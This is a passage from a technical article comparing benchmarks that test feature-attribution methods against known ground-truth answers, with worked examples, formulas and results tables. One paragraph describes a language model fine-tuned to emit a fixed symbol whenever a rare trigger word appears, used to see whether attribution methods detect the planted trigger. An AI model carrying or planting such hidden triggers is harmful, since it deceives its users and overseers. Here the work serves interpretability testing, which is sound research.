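That conclusion is slightly too strong, because 50% accuracy on two images means that the network got one right and one wrong, and a central object could still have changed its score without changing the label. The experiment also can't show how often trained networks do this. But one case is enough to show that perfect accuracy doesn't validate the key. Zhou and colleagues found a related problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. Its designers had matched the backgrounds perfectly to the labels and treated the background as the correct attribution, but a network trained on these images could reach high accuracy from the background, the animal or both.

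In both cases, the planted features duplicate each other. The central object and the edge object each determine the class, so under functional dependence they are separate correct answers, and an answer key that requires both is wrong. Perfect accuracy is more informative when every planted feature is necessary, as each one is on a complete cube. A model that returns the right label for every input in the support has the same smallest sets as the labels, because the definition uses only inputs and outputs. But a tester usually measures accuracy on a sample, and many attribution methods explain a probability instead of a label. Two networks can give the same label for every input while their probabilities depend on different features.

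Recent benchmarks still use accuracy to justify their ground truth. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% test accuracy, so the researchers took the pixels of the shape as the ground truth. This is good evidence that the networks don't rely on the surrounding scene, but weaker evidence that they use the whole shape, since a network might recognise a square by its corners. A method that correctly highlighted only the corners would then score lower. The background visible inside an empty circle is also informative, because it distinguishes the circle from a filled one.

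### Explaining the known mapping

Afchar and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by explaining the exact formula for the label's probability instead of a trained network. This works for methods that need only outputs or slopes. But a formula has no network layers, so it can't be used to test Grad-CAM, which reads the activations of an inner layer, or attention weights, which are part of some networks. It also doesn't suit selector-predictors, which have to learn from examples. The formula is smoother than many trained networks, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on a network that behaves erratically between its training points.

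### Setting the weights or rules by hand

Zhang and colleagues use a neural network but choose its weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with patches of four colours on a dark background and returns the colour with the most pixels. It is built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, two layers of these units can check whether x is greater than i, and a further unit can check whether x equals N:

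above_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals_N(x) = ReLU(above_{N−1}(x) − above_N(x))

If N is 5, an input of 5 is above 4 but not above 5, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 6 is above both, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network checks each number this way, adds the three results and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour.

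The answer key gives 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. Pixels of the same colour get equal credit because each adds exactly one to the count. This key explains the network's scores. As an explanation of only which colour wins, it would include more pixels than necessary. In an image of 100 pixels, 60 of them orange, any 51 orange pixels are enough to determine that orange wins.

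Zhang and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution covers. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when it had to separate pixels that supported the winning colour from those that opposed it.
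- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a nearly black grey.
- LIME, which scores segments of an image instead of single pixels, failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with two others.

The results also depended on the task. IBA, which restricts the information passing through an inner layer, ranked second of eight methods on the colour network. It beat only random and constant scores on another hand-built network, which counted white pixels and returned the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore count failure as evidence against a method, but don't take a pass as proof that it works in general.

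They also used the colour network to test a common substitute for an answer key. The Insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the order given by their attribution scores and measures how the output changes. Its ranking of attribution methods had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ranking from the answer key. When they gave the network unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might have, the correlation fell to 0.02.

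Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built a separate small network for each of several behaviours, such as adding features, cancelling one feature with another, or computing AND. Every method they tried had zero or near-zero error on a plain weighted sum, but cancellation was harder. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk by 4 points unless the patient has taken a drug that reduces fever, in which case the temperature has no net effect.

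| Attribution | Temperature | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| XAI-Units key | −4 | 4 |
| Shapley values, with neither present as the baseline | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient methods, if the network is flat here | 0 | 0 |

In the experiment, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 and a sampled version of Shapley values had 0.055. Some of the Shapley error arises because the key removes the drug first and then the temperature, while Shapley values average over both orders. Setting the weights by hand makes the network's behaviour certain, but the tester still has to decide how to divide the credit.

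A hand-built network can also exaggerate a method's weakness. On an ordinary network trained to do the same cancellation, the error of Integrated Gradients was only 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero. For OR, the difference was much larger with a method that multiplies each feature by its gradient, whose error was 3.287 on the hand-built network and 0.066 on the trained one.

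Hand-built networks are particularly useful for finding software errors. In one XAI-Units test, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, should assign these features zero attribution. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong output. When they corrected it, the error fell to zero.

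A classifier can also follow explicit rules, like the toy heart-risk model. Guidotti (2021) generated such classifiers for *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth*. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, including Guidotti, point out that these classifiers can only test methods that learn about a model from its inputs and outputs. The tester knows for certain what determines the output of a set of rules, but the rules have no inner layers to examine.

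### Planting a cue in real data

To test a trained network on realistic data, Zhou and colleagues modify an existing dataset so that only a planted cue can explain high accuracy. For two classes, they do this in three steps:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content can then have an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.
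2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network and check that its accuracy is well above the limit from step 1.

With r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label. On a test set of 200 images, the probability that a model that doesn't use the cue classifies at least 190 correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring and three other kinds of cue. Test accuracy was above 95% in 70 of the runs. They then measured how much of each method's attribution fell within the region that the cue could affect. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image.

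The methods generally detected a watermark better than its absence. A network can classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing, so the correct attribution is to the empty place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the watermark's region as correct for both classes. Marking only visible watermarks as relevant would wrongly penalise a method that highlighted the empty place.

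When r is above 0.5, the original content is still partly useful. The researchers therefore derived a minimum share of the credit for the cue, using a Shapley calculation that divides accuracy between the cue and the original content. For a nearly perfect classifier, the cue's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. As r rose, SHAP's attribution to watermarks clearly fell, as expected, but its attribution to the other cues showed no such trend.

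The procedure works for text too. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weights, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Nearly all the rationale models, which are selector-predictors for text, selected the articles almost perfectly. However, when only half of each review had informative articles, these models sometimes selected uninformative ones from the other half.

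High accuracy shows that the network uses the cue, but not which part of it. If a review contains six informative articles, one is enough to determine the label. Zhou and colleagues' measure for images allows for this by adding up the attribution within the cue's region rather than requiring every pixel to score highly. The original content may also slightly influence the network's probabilities, even if it rarely changes the label, so a small amount of attribution outside the region is not always a mistake.

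In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) keep most of the original data unchanged and add 20% more examples with planted words. In the simplest version, one invented word means a positive label and another means a negative label. In a harder version, both words appear and their order determines the label. They also insert single words from the harder rules into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so the network can't rely on one word alone.

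They then run two checks on a test set in which every example follows the planted rule. A network trained on the modified data should be close to 100% accurate, and theirs scored at least 99.7%. A network trained only on the original data should be at chance, and theirs scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the networks could still classify normal reviews. With a fully synthetic dataset, a network could learn to recognise only the positive word and label everything else negative. Mixing the two kinds of data prevents this shortcut because the network also has to classify ordinary reviews.

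Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple planted rules. Technical choices, such as which baseline to use or whether to explain a probability or the score it is computed from, could make a large difference. A protocol like this is therefore best used to choose a method for finding a particular kind of shortcut. A method that finds an invented word may still miss a subtle grammatical pattern.

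XAI-Units applies the idea to a language model with one billion parameters. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it to return a fixed symbol whenever an unusual English word appeared in the prompt. Both did so every time, but the more aggressively trained version solved only 8% of a set of maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original model. On the aggressively trained version, removing one word at a time gave the trigger a perfect score of 1, and Shapley sampling gave it 0.67. On the other version, which was more realistic because it otherwise still behaved normally, no method scored above 0.08.

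### Intervening on the trained model

Another approach is to measure which features a trained network responds to. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced images of cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The parts come in different versions, giving 2,592 possible combinations, 50 of which serve as the classes. The tester removes one part, runs the network again and records how much the score for the bird's class falls. A good attribution method should give more credit to parts whose removal has a larger effect.

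To remove a part, Hesse and colleagues render the bird again without it. They include such incomplete birds in the training set so that the network isn't tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. If the remaining parts match several classes, they count all of those classes as correct. Training on incomplete birds also makes it harder for the network to rely on one distinctive part, since that part is sometimes missing.

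Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of each part separately assumes that the parts contribute independently, so they add a check based on sets of parts. Because they know all 50 classes, they can list every set of parts that is enough to identify a bird. They then measure how much of the best-matching sufficient set an explanation highlights. This is close to functional dependence with ties allowed. But an explanation can get a perfect score by highlighting a sufficient set that the network doesn't use. It can also get one by highlighting every part, so they need a separate check for irrelevant parts.

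Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the intervention approach to three other types of data in September 2026:

- **Binary images** are black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. Without colour, some classes look identical, which leaves 47.
- **Time series** record the distance from the centre of the bird to each point along its outline, with up to 1,251 points.
- **Tables** have three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

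In each case, the correct importance of a component S is the change in the model's output after an intervention:

importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

For silhouettes and time series, the intervention removes a part of the bird. For tables, it lowers one feature by one step. The key describes the trained model, so it can be valid even if the model makes mistakes. This matters because the time-series model had an F1 score of only 0.63, compared with 0.89 for silhouettes and 0.98 for tables.

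They tested nine methods, counting separately two versions of T-SHAP, a Shapley method for time series. No data type suited all nine. The table gives each method's similarity to the key, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
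| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

RISE masks random parts of the input and averages the results. LORE fits simple rules near the input and derives its scores from them.

The gradient scored 0.980 largely because the test lowers a feature by 0.01 and measures the change in output, which is almost the same calculation as measuring the slope. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored lower partly because they measured the change from a baseline of zero instead. KernelSHAP's very low score on time series may come from treating each of more than a thousand points as a separate feature, or from the limited background data it used.

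On silhouettes, the ranking also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity but came first, with 0.932, on a measure of how well scores separate relevant locations from random ones. The three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on that measure, where 0.5 is chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separates the bird from the background well but doesn't divide the credit correctly among the bird's parts.

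### What changing one feature at a time can miss

AND shows how an intervention can give the wrong answer key even when we know exactly how the model works. At (0, 0), the output is 0 and stays 0 if we change either bit alone, so both bits get zero importance. But under functional dependence, either bit's value is enough to determine the output.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Effect of changing x₁ alone | Effect of changing x₂ alone | Credit in XAI-Units | Smallest set |
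|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | none | none | shared equally | {1} or {2} |
| (1, 0) | 0 | none | output becomes 1 | all to x₂ | {2} |
| (0, 1) | 0 | output becomes 1 | none | all to x₁ | {1} |
| (1, 1) | 1 | output becomes 0 | output becomes 0 | shared equally | {1, 2} |

XAI-Units avoids the two zeros by changing both bits at once, then dividing the change in output between the bits that had to change. Both bits then get equal credit at (0, 0) and at (1, 1), so the key is the same whether either bit is enough or both are necessary. Zhou and colleagues describe the matching problem for OR. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes them in sequence makes the first one look useless.

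Trying every possible value of each feature, one feature at a time, would find only the indispensable features, which aren't always enough to determine the output, as with Patient 3. To find a complete set, we have to hold sets of features fixed and change all the others together. A bird has five parts, so there are only 32 sets to check, although removing a part is only one way to change it.

The direction and size of the change matter as well. The table experiment only lowers features. If we did the same with AND at (1, 0), lowering the first bit would have no effect, and the second bit, which fixes the output, couldn't go any lower. Small changes can also give credit to unnecessary features. In the table data, the label is 1 if

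0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

If x₁ = 0.1, the sum can't exceed about 0.45, so the first feature alone makes the label 0. But the network returns a probability, which may still change slightly when we lower either of the other features. The intervention would then give all three features some importance.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Realism | Certainty of the ground truth | Methods it can test |
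|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the known mapping (Afchar and colleagues) | low, since there is no trained network | exact under the chosen definition | those that need only outputs or gradients |
| Set a network's weights by hand (Zhang and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | low to moderate, with real network layers but artificial weights | the behaviour is certain, but the division of credit depends on the definition | most methods for explaining a finished network, including those that use its layers |
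| Write explicit rules (Guidotti) | low | the rules are certain | those that need only inputs and outputs |
| Plant a cue in real data (Zhou and colleagues; Bastings and colleagues) | high, apart from the artificial cue | strong evidence that the network uses the cue, but not which part of it | nearly all, including attention and selector-predictors |
| Intervene on a trained model (Hesse and colleagues; Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | moderate, with trained models but synthetic data | exact for the change measured, but single changes can miss features that substitute for one another | any whose output converts to scores for the same components |

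## Scoring the methods and reading the results

The tester runs each attribution method on the model and compares its answers with the answer key. Most methods return a score for each feature, while a key based on functional dependence is a set of features. The tester therefore needs a rule for turning scores into a set, and the choice of rule can change which method does best.

### Turning scores into a selection

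The simplest rule keeps the k features with the highest scores. It works when every correct set has the same size, but setting k to that size uses part of the answer.

For most methods, Afchar and colleagues use a relative threshold instead. For each input, they keep every feature whose score is more than µ times the highest score. With µ = 0.5, this rule keeps only smoking for Patient 1, whose Shapley values are 0.46, −0.04 and −0.04. The number of selected features can vary between inputs, but the top feature always passes if its score is positive, even when the output is almost constant. The tester also has to decide whether to use signed scores or absolute values. Patient 3's values are all negative, and smoking has the lowest score unless we take absolute values first.

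For methods that score whole sets of features, Afchar and colleagues select the smallest set whose score is above a threshold η. This rule needs a fallback for inputs where no set passes. With the same noise as in the five-point example, the planted label has a probability of only about 0.72 at a corner of a complete three-dimensional cube, even if we know all three features. If η is 0.76, no set passes there. One fallback is to return the set with the highest score.

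Testers should choose thresholds on separate tasks, because tuning on the scored tasks makes the results better than they would be on new ones. Even tuning on separate tasks requires known answers. Someone explaining a real model doesn't have these, so they may do worse than the test results suggest.

### Measures of agreement

Exact match counts a selection as correct only if it is identical to the set in the key, so finding nine of ten features scores zero. Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of selected features that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's features that the method selected. We need both, because selecting every feature always gives perfect recall. But partial credit can be misleading when features interact. In XOR, selecting one of the two features gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, even though that feature alone doesn't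 help predict the output.

Ranking measures need no threshold. Spearman correlation compares how the method's scores and the key's scores order the features. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for random ones. Top-k precision is the share of the method's k highest-ranked features that are also among the key's top k.

Other measures compare the sizes of the scores, usually after converting them to positive shares that add up to 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use two of these. If eⱼ is the method's share for feature j and gⱼ is the key's share, then

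similarity = Σⱼ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

KL divergence = Σⱼ gⱼ ln(gⱼ / eⱼ)

Similarity ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match and becomes very large if the method gives a score near zero to a feature with credit in the key. In practice, a small added constant prevents division by zero. On the bird silhouettes described earlier, LIME had the worst similarity of six methods but the best KL divergence, 1.217, probably because it spread its scores over the whole bird and so rarely gave a relevant part a score near zero.

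A simpler measure is the share of the total score that goes to irrelevant features. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) calls this "noise feature mass", and Raskutti and colleagues use much the same quantity. It doesn't detect when a method overlooks relevant features. If six features are relevant, a method that gives all the credit to one of them still gets a perfect 0. The share is also undefined when a method scores every feature zero, as MinShap did on three of Raskutti and colleagues' ten kinds of data.

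### One prediction under three measures

Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application, and the answer key assigns 0.6 of the credit to income, 0.4 to debt and none to age or postcode, so the correct set is {income, debt}. The table shows scores for three invented methods, with the threshold for exact match set at half the top score.

| | Income | Debt | Age | Postcode | Exact match | Spearman | Similarity |
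|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | no | **1.00** | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **yes** | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Method C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | no | 0.95 | **0.80** |

Each method does best on one measure. A ranks the features correctly, but its score for debt is below the threshold. B selects the right set but ranks debt above income. C's scores are closest to the key overall, although its score for age is not zero and its selection leaves out debt.

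The threshold affects the result as much as the measure does. If we lower it to a tenth of the top score, A selects the correct set, while B selects all four features. A tester who chose the threshold after seeing the results could therefore make either method win.

### Ties, several correct answers and chance

When an input has several correct sets, as Patient 3 does, the tester can compare the method's selection with each of them and keep the best result. This also makes guessing easier. A random non-empty subset of Patient 3's three features has a two in seven chance of being correct, compared with one in seven if the answer key listed only one set.

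Tied scores can inflate top-k precision. Designers often put the planted features in the first columns, as Katakam does. If the software breaks ties by column order, a method that gives every feature the same score could get perfect precision. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

Ties in the key can also make a perfect Spearman correlation almost impossible. One of Katakam's datasets has 5 relevant features and 15 noise features, and every noise feature has a value of zero in the key. A method that ranks the relevant features perfectly but gives the noise features 15 different scores can only reach 0.76, so a correlation of 0.7 on this dataset is close to the maximum for such a method.

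If Afchar and colleagues' tasks are evenly split among feature counts from 2 to 11, guessing one feature at random is right about 20% of the time when the answer is a single feature. Guessing a non-empty set of features at random is right about 6% of the time.

### The results of Afchar and colleagues

Afchar and colleagues tested the methods on the 1,000 single-feature and 1,000 multi-feature tasks described earlier, measuring exact match at the centres of the Gaussian clouds. They tuned each method's threshold on 100 other multi-feature tasks and used that threshold for both sets of results. For the single-feature tasks, they also reported the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring feature, which relies on knowing that the answer is one feature.

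| Method | What it works from | Threshold | Single-feature | Single-feature, size known | Multi-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full additive model | exact conditional probabilities | 0.76 | 100% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Additive model, single features only | exact conditional probabilities | 0.18 × top | 100% | 100% | 24.5% |
| Sampled Shapley values | exact conditional probabilities | 0.73 × top | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |
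| SHAP with a mean baseline | exact formula | 0.28 × top | 23.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gradient | exact slopes | 0.67 × top | 33.5% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | exact slopes | 0.52 × top | 38.5% | 80.6% | 18.5% |
| LIME, categorical version | exact formula | 0.23 × top | 32.4% | 61.9% | 16.2% |
| LIME, continuous version | exact formula | 0.61 × top | 10.6% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| L2X | random samples | 0.82 × top | 51.8% | 52.5% | 23.7% |
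| INVASE | random samples | 0.55 × top | 26.5% | 35.5% | 7.4% |

Unlike ordinary fitted models, the additive models here compute the probability of each class given a set of features and use the highest as that set's score. The version limited to single features is perfect on single-feature tasks but fails on most of the others. Allowing pairs raises its multi-feature accuracy to 52.5%, triples to 74.1% and sets of four to 81.2%. The full model, which considers sets of any size, adds only half a point, which is within the margin of error.

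The gradient usually ranks the right feature first, but its score falls from 87.8% to 33.5% when a threshold determines how many features to keep, so the threshold must also be admitting wrong ones. Part of this drop may arise because Afchar and colleagues tuned the fixed threshold on tasks where the answer often has several features. L2X's score hardly changes, because its main problem is selecting the wrong feature. Which method scores higher on single-feature tasks therefore depends on whether the tester reveals the number of features in the answer.

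The two Shapley calculations differ only in whether they average the model's outputs or its inputs. The version that averages inputs, SHAP with a mean baseline, scores only 37.9% on single-feature tasks even when given the number of features in the answer, compared with about 20% for guessing.

INVASE's 7.4% on multi-feature tasks is close to the 6% we would expect from random sets. Exact match may make INVASE look worse than it is, because it counts a selection with one extra feature the same as one that is completely wrong. Afchar and colleagues don't report precision or recall.

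These results date from 2021 and apply to particular versions of the methods. Later tests support some of the same warnings but don't produce a consistent ranking. In the 2026 tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the best method depended on the type of data. L2X and INVASE also made poor selections on Jethani and colleagues' datasets, so the selectors' low scores here are unlikely to be due only to the cube design.

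### Was the comparison fair?

The full additive model has a large advantage because its score is the relaxed definition of functional dependence. It is given the exact probability of the label for every set of features, and it picks the smallest set above a threshold. Its 81.7% shows how well the definition recovers the planted answers with added noise and a single threshold for all tasks. This result is weaker evidence that an additive model would do well on real data, where we would have to estimate those probabilities.

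The full additive model's errors may come partly from the threshold and the planted answers. The clouds make some labels more certain than others, so a threshold that is right for one input can be too strict or too lenient for another. Some planted answers may also be wrong if the data include deleted-corner errors like those described earlier.

The sampled Shapley values are a more independent success, because their formula differs from the definition. But they also use the exact conditional probabilities, which a user wouldn't normally have. Afchar and colleagues calculated the Shapley values exactly in up to seven dimensions, and sampled up to 128 orders above that. Raising the limit to 512 made no significant difference, so sampling error probably explains little of the gap between the Shapley values and the full additive model.

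The other methods received exact formulas, while L2X and INVASE had to learn the task from random samples, so their errors include training errors. This is realistic for selector-predictors, which always have to learn, but the other methods would also be affected by training errors in practice. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary network on the same samples and apply the gradient and Shapley methods to it. Training also made L2X and INVASE much slower. On the single-feature tasks, INVASE took more than 45 hours of total computing time, while the gradient took 2 seconds.

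INVASE was also at a disadvantage because Afchar and colleagues used the same penalty for every task. They tried eight values from 0.005 to 1 and chose 0.01, although no value was clearly best. With small penalties, INVASE kept almost every feature, and with large ones its predictor did no better than chance. A separate penalty for each task might have helped, but they report that INVASE usually failed to select the correct features at any value.

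The tuned thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.82 of the top score, so a threshold that suits one method can be quite wrong for another. Using the same threshold for all of them would have favoured the methods it happened to suit. Tuning each method separately is fairer, but the results then show only how the methods perform with good thresholds.

### Tests favour methods that share their definition

A test favours a method that calculates something close to the key. This can happen even when the key is correct under its stated definition, and even for very simple models. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove it for linear models and a common measure called Deletion. Deletion replaces features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the output falls. The tester has to choose what to replace them with:

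- If the replacement is zero, the best possible Deletion score goes to input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time.
- If the tester adds uniform noise to the features instead, the best score goes to plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

A small example shows where the difference comes from. Let f = x₁ + 3x₂, and take the input (6, 1). Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 3. But adding 0.5 to the first feature changes the output by only 0.5, while adding 0.5 to the second changes it by 1.5. So which feature matters more depends on whether we set the features to zero or add a small amount to them.

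Picard and colleagues found the same problem with a large image classifier. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the Deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement. The Insertion ranking was more stable, but its stability isn't good evidence that the ranking is right, because most of the Insertion score came from images unlike the training data.

Functional dependence has the same kind of bias. In Afchar and colleagues' test, methods that use conditional probabilities do best. In Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table test, a key based on small changes to one feature favours the gradient. Neither result shows that the top-scoring methods are best for every purpose.

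### A benchmark with a gradient-based key

Katakam's benchmark, from May 2026, is a useful contrast because its key is built from slopes. It has three kinds of synthetic table, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise. In the interaction data, the formulas are

s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂, s₁ = x₃x₄ + x₅, s₂ = x₀x₃ + x₁x₄

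For each input, the key multiplies the slope of the score function with respect to each feature by the feature's distance from its average. It then takes absolute values and scales them to add up to 1.

AGOP-IxG, the method that Katakam proposes, multiplies much the same two quantities, but it takes the slopes from a trained network and filters them first. If gᵢ is the list of slopes for training example i, the filter starts from the matrix

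M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

This matrix, called the average gradient outer product, records the directions in which the network's output tends to vary across the training data. The method drops the weakest directions to get a simpler matrix M_K, then scores feature j as

(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(g M_K)ⱼ

where g is the list of slopes at the input and x̄ⱼ is the feature's average. The table gives averages over four runs. Lower is better for the noise share, and higher is better elsewhere.

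| Method | Linear: Spearman | Linear: top-5 precision | Linear: noise share | Interaction: Spearman | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

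AGOP-IxG also had the best Spearman correlation and noise share on the third dataset, but SHAP's top-k precision was 0.001 higher. On the linear data, LIME had the highest top-5 precision even though it gave noise features more than twice as much credit as AGOP-IxG did. This is possible because top-5 precision does not account for the size of the scores.

Like the key, input × gradient multiplies slopes by feature values, yet it ranks last on the linear data. The key's slopes come from the true formulas, while the methods explain a trained network, so the filter must account for most of AGOP-IxG's advantage over input × gradient.

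That advantage may arise because the filter removes meaningless irregularities in the slopes, or because it hides noise features that the network uses. The network's output matched every training label, including some that the added noise had made wrong, so the network must have memorised some errors. It may have used noise features to do so. In that case, a method that reported them would be right about the network but would score lower against the answer key.

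Katakam leaves out inputs that the network misclassified, because the network may have used different features for them. But a correct prediction can also rely on noise features. Lee and colleagues, who built the hand-set networks in XAI-Units, argue that answers derived from synthetic data can be trusted only when the tester also builds the model by hand. By this standard, the benchmark is good evidence that AGOP-IxG recovers the formula used to generate the data, but weaker evidence that the method explains the network.

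The key can also differ from functional dependence. In the interaction data, suppose x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and all other features are 0. Class 0 then scores 1 and the other two classes score 0. With all averages at 0, the key for the winning score gives all the credit to x₂. But a large enough x₅ would make class 1 win, so x₅ belongs to every set that fixes the label. The key gives x₅ no credit because it is computed only from the slopes of the winning score.

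The methods performed almost identically on two real datasets. Katakam tested them with ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test described earlier, using each method's feature ranking averaged over the whole dataset. The gap between the best and worst methods was 0.0065 on income data and 0.0091 on credit data, where the measure was around 0.4. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the credit data. Katakam points out that AGOP-IxG explains single predictions, while this test uses averages. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means that only the synthetic data supports the method's lead on single predictions.

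### Reporting the results

To make a test's bias visible, a results table should state the definition behind the answer key, what information each method received, and which methods calculate the key's quantity or something close to it. For Afchar and colleagues' experiment, the table would list the full additive model as a reference, separate from methods that use a different formula. The table should also include thresholds, the result of random guessing and, where ties limit a measure, its highest attainable value.

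Raskutti and colleagues' experiment is a good model because they kept each method's scores fixed and changed only the answer key. In one of their datasets, every relevant feature has a highly correlated copy that the formula for the label doesn't use. Ranking features by their correlation with the label gives these copies high scores, which is correct under the marginal notion but wrong under the conditional, risk-based, functional and causal ones. Readers who saw the result for only one notion couldn't tell whether the method had failed or had measured a different notion. Raskutti and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods on a benchmark unless they are known to target the same notion.

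Testers should also report results separately for each number of features and each size of answer. An overall average can hide the difference between a method that is slightly unreliable everywhere and one that fails whenever three features interact. Margins of error also help when comparing methods. The 95% intervals for Afchar and colleagues' full additive model and the version limited to sets of four are 81.7% ± 1.1 and 81.2% ± 1.1, so the half-point difference is no reason to prefer the slower full model.

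## Judging attributions when the right answer is unknown

People who explain a real model don't know the correct attributions. They can still compare a method's selections with one another, or change the input and run the model again.

### Comparing selections for matching inputs

Afchar and colleagues suggest that the earlier check for learned selectors could also be used on real data. An input passes if the selector picks no additional features for any input that has the same values on the features selected for the first. The check relies on complementary dependence, the property that if a set of features fixes the output at one input, it also fixes the output at every input with the same values on those features.

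The table gives the share of inputs that passed on the multi-feature tasks, next to each method's accuracy.

| Method | Inputs that pass | Correct selections |
|---|---|---|
| Full additive model | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 79.5% | 74.3% |
| Gradient | 61.6% | 26.5% |
| Additive model, single features only | 61.5% | 24.5% |
| INVASE | 61.3% | 7.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.7% | 18.5% |
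| L2X | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| SHAP with a mean baseline | 23.7% | 15.7% |

Across all 17 methods in the experiment, the correlation between pass rate and accuracy was 0.88. This is encouraging because calculating the pass rate doesn't require knowing the right answer. But INVASE, the least accurate method, passed about as often as the gradient, so a moderate pass rate is weak evidence that a method selects the right features.

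Afchar and colleagues advise against designing a method to maximise its pass rate, because a method can pass on every input by always selecting all the features or always selecting none. A method that always selects some other fixed set, such as age alone for every heart patient, would also pass.

### A correct selection that fails the check

The check can also reject correct selections, as it did when Patient 2 and Patient 4 had different smallest sets. The following example, which isn't in the paper, shows why. A fire alarm sounds if it detects smoke (x₁) or heat (x₂), unless someone has muted it (x₃):

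f = (x₁ or x₂) and not x₃

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Alarm | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | silent | {1, 2} |
| (0, 0, 1) | silent | {3} |
| (1, 0, 0) | sounds | {1, 3} |
| (0, 1, 0) | sounds | {2, 3} |
| (1, 1, 0) | sounds | {1, 3} or {2, 3} |
| the other three muted inputs | silent | {3} |

The first two inputs each have a single smallest set, and they match on smoke and heat. The check therefore requires {1, 2} to contain {3}, which it doesn't, so a method that selects correctly fails the check at (0, 0, 0).

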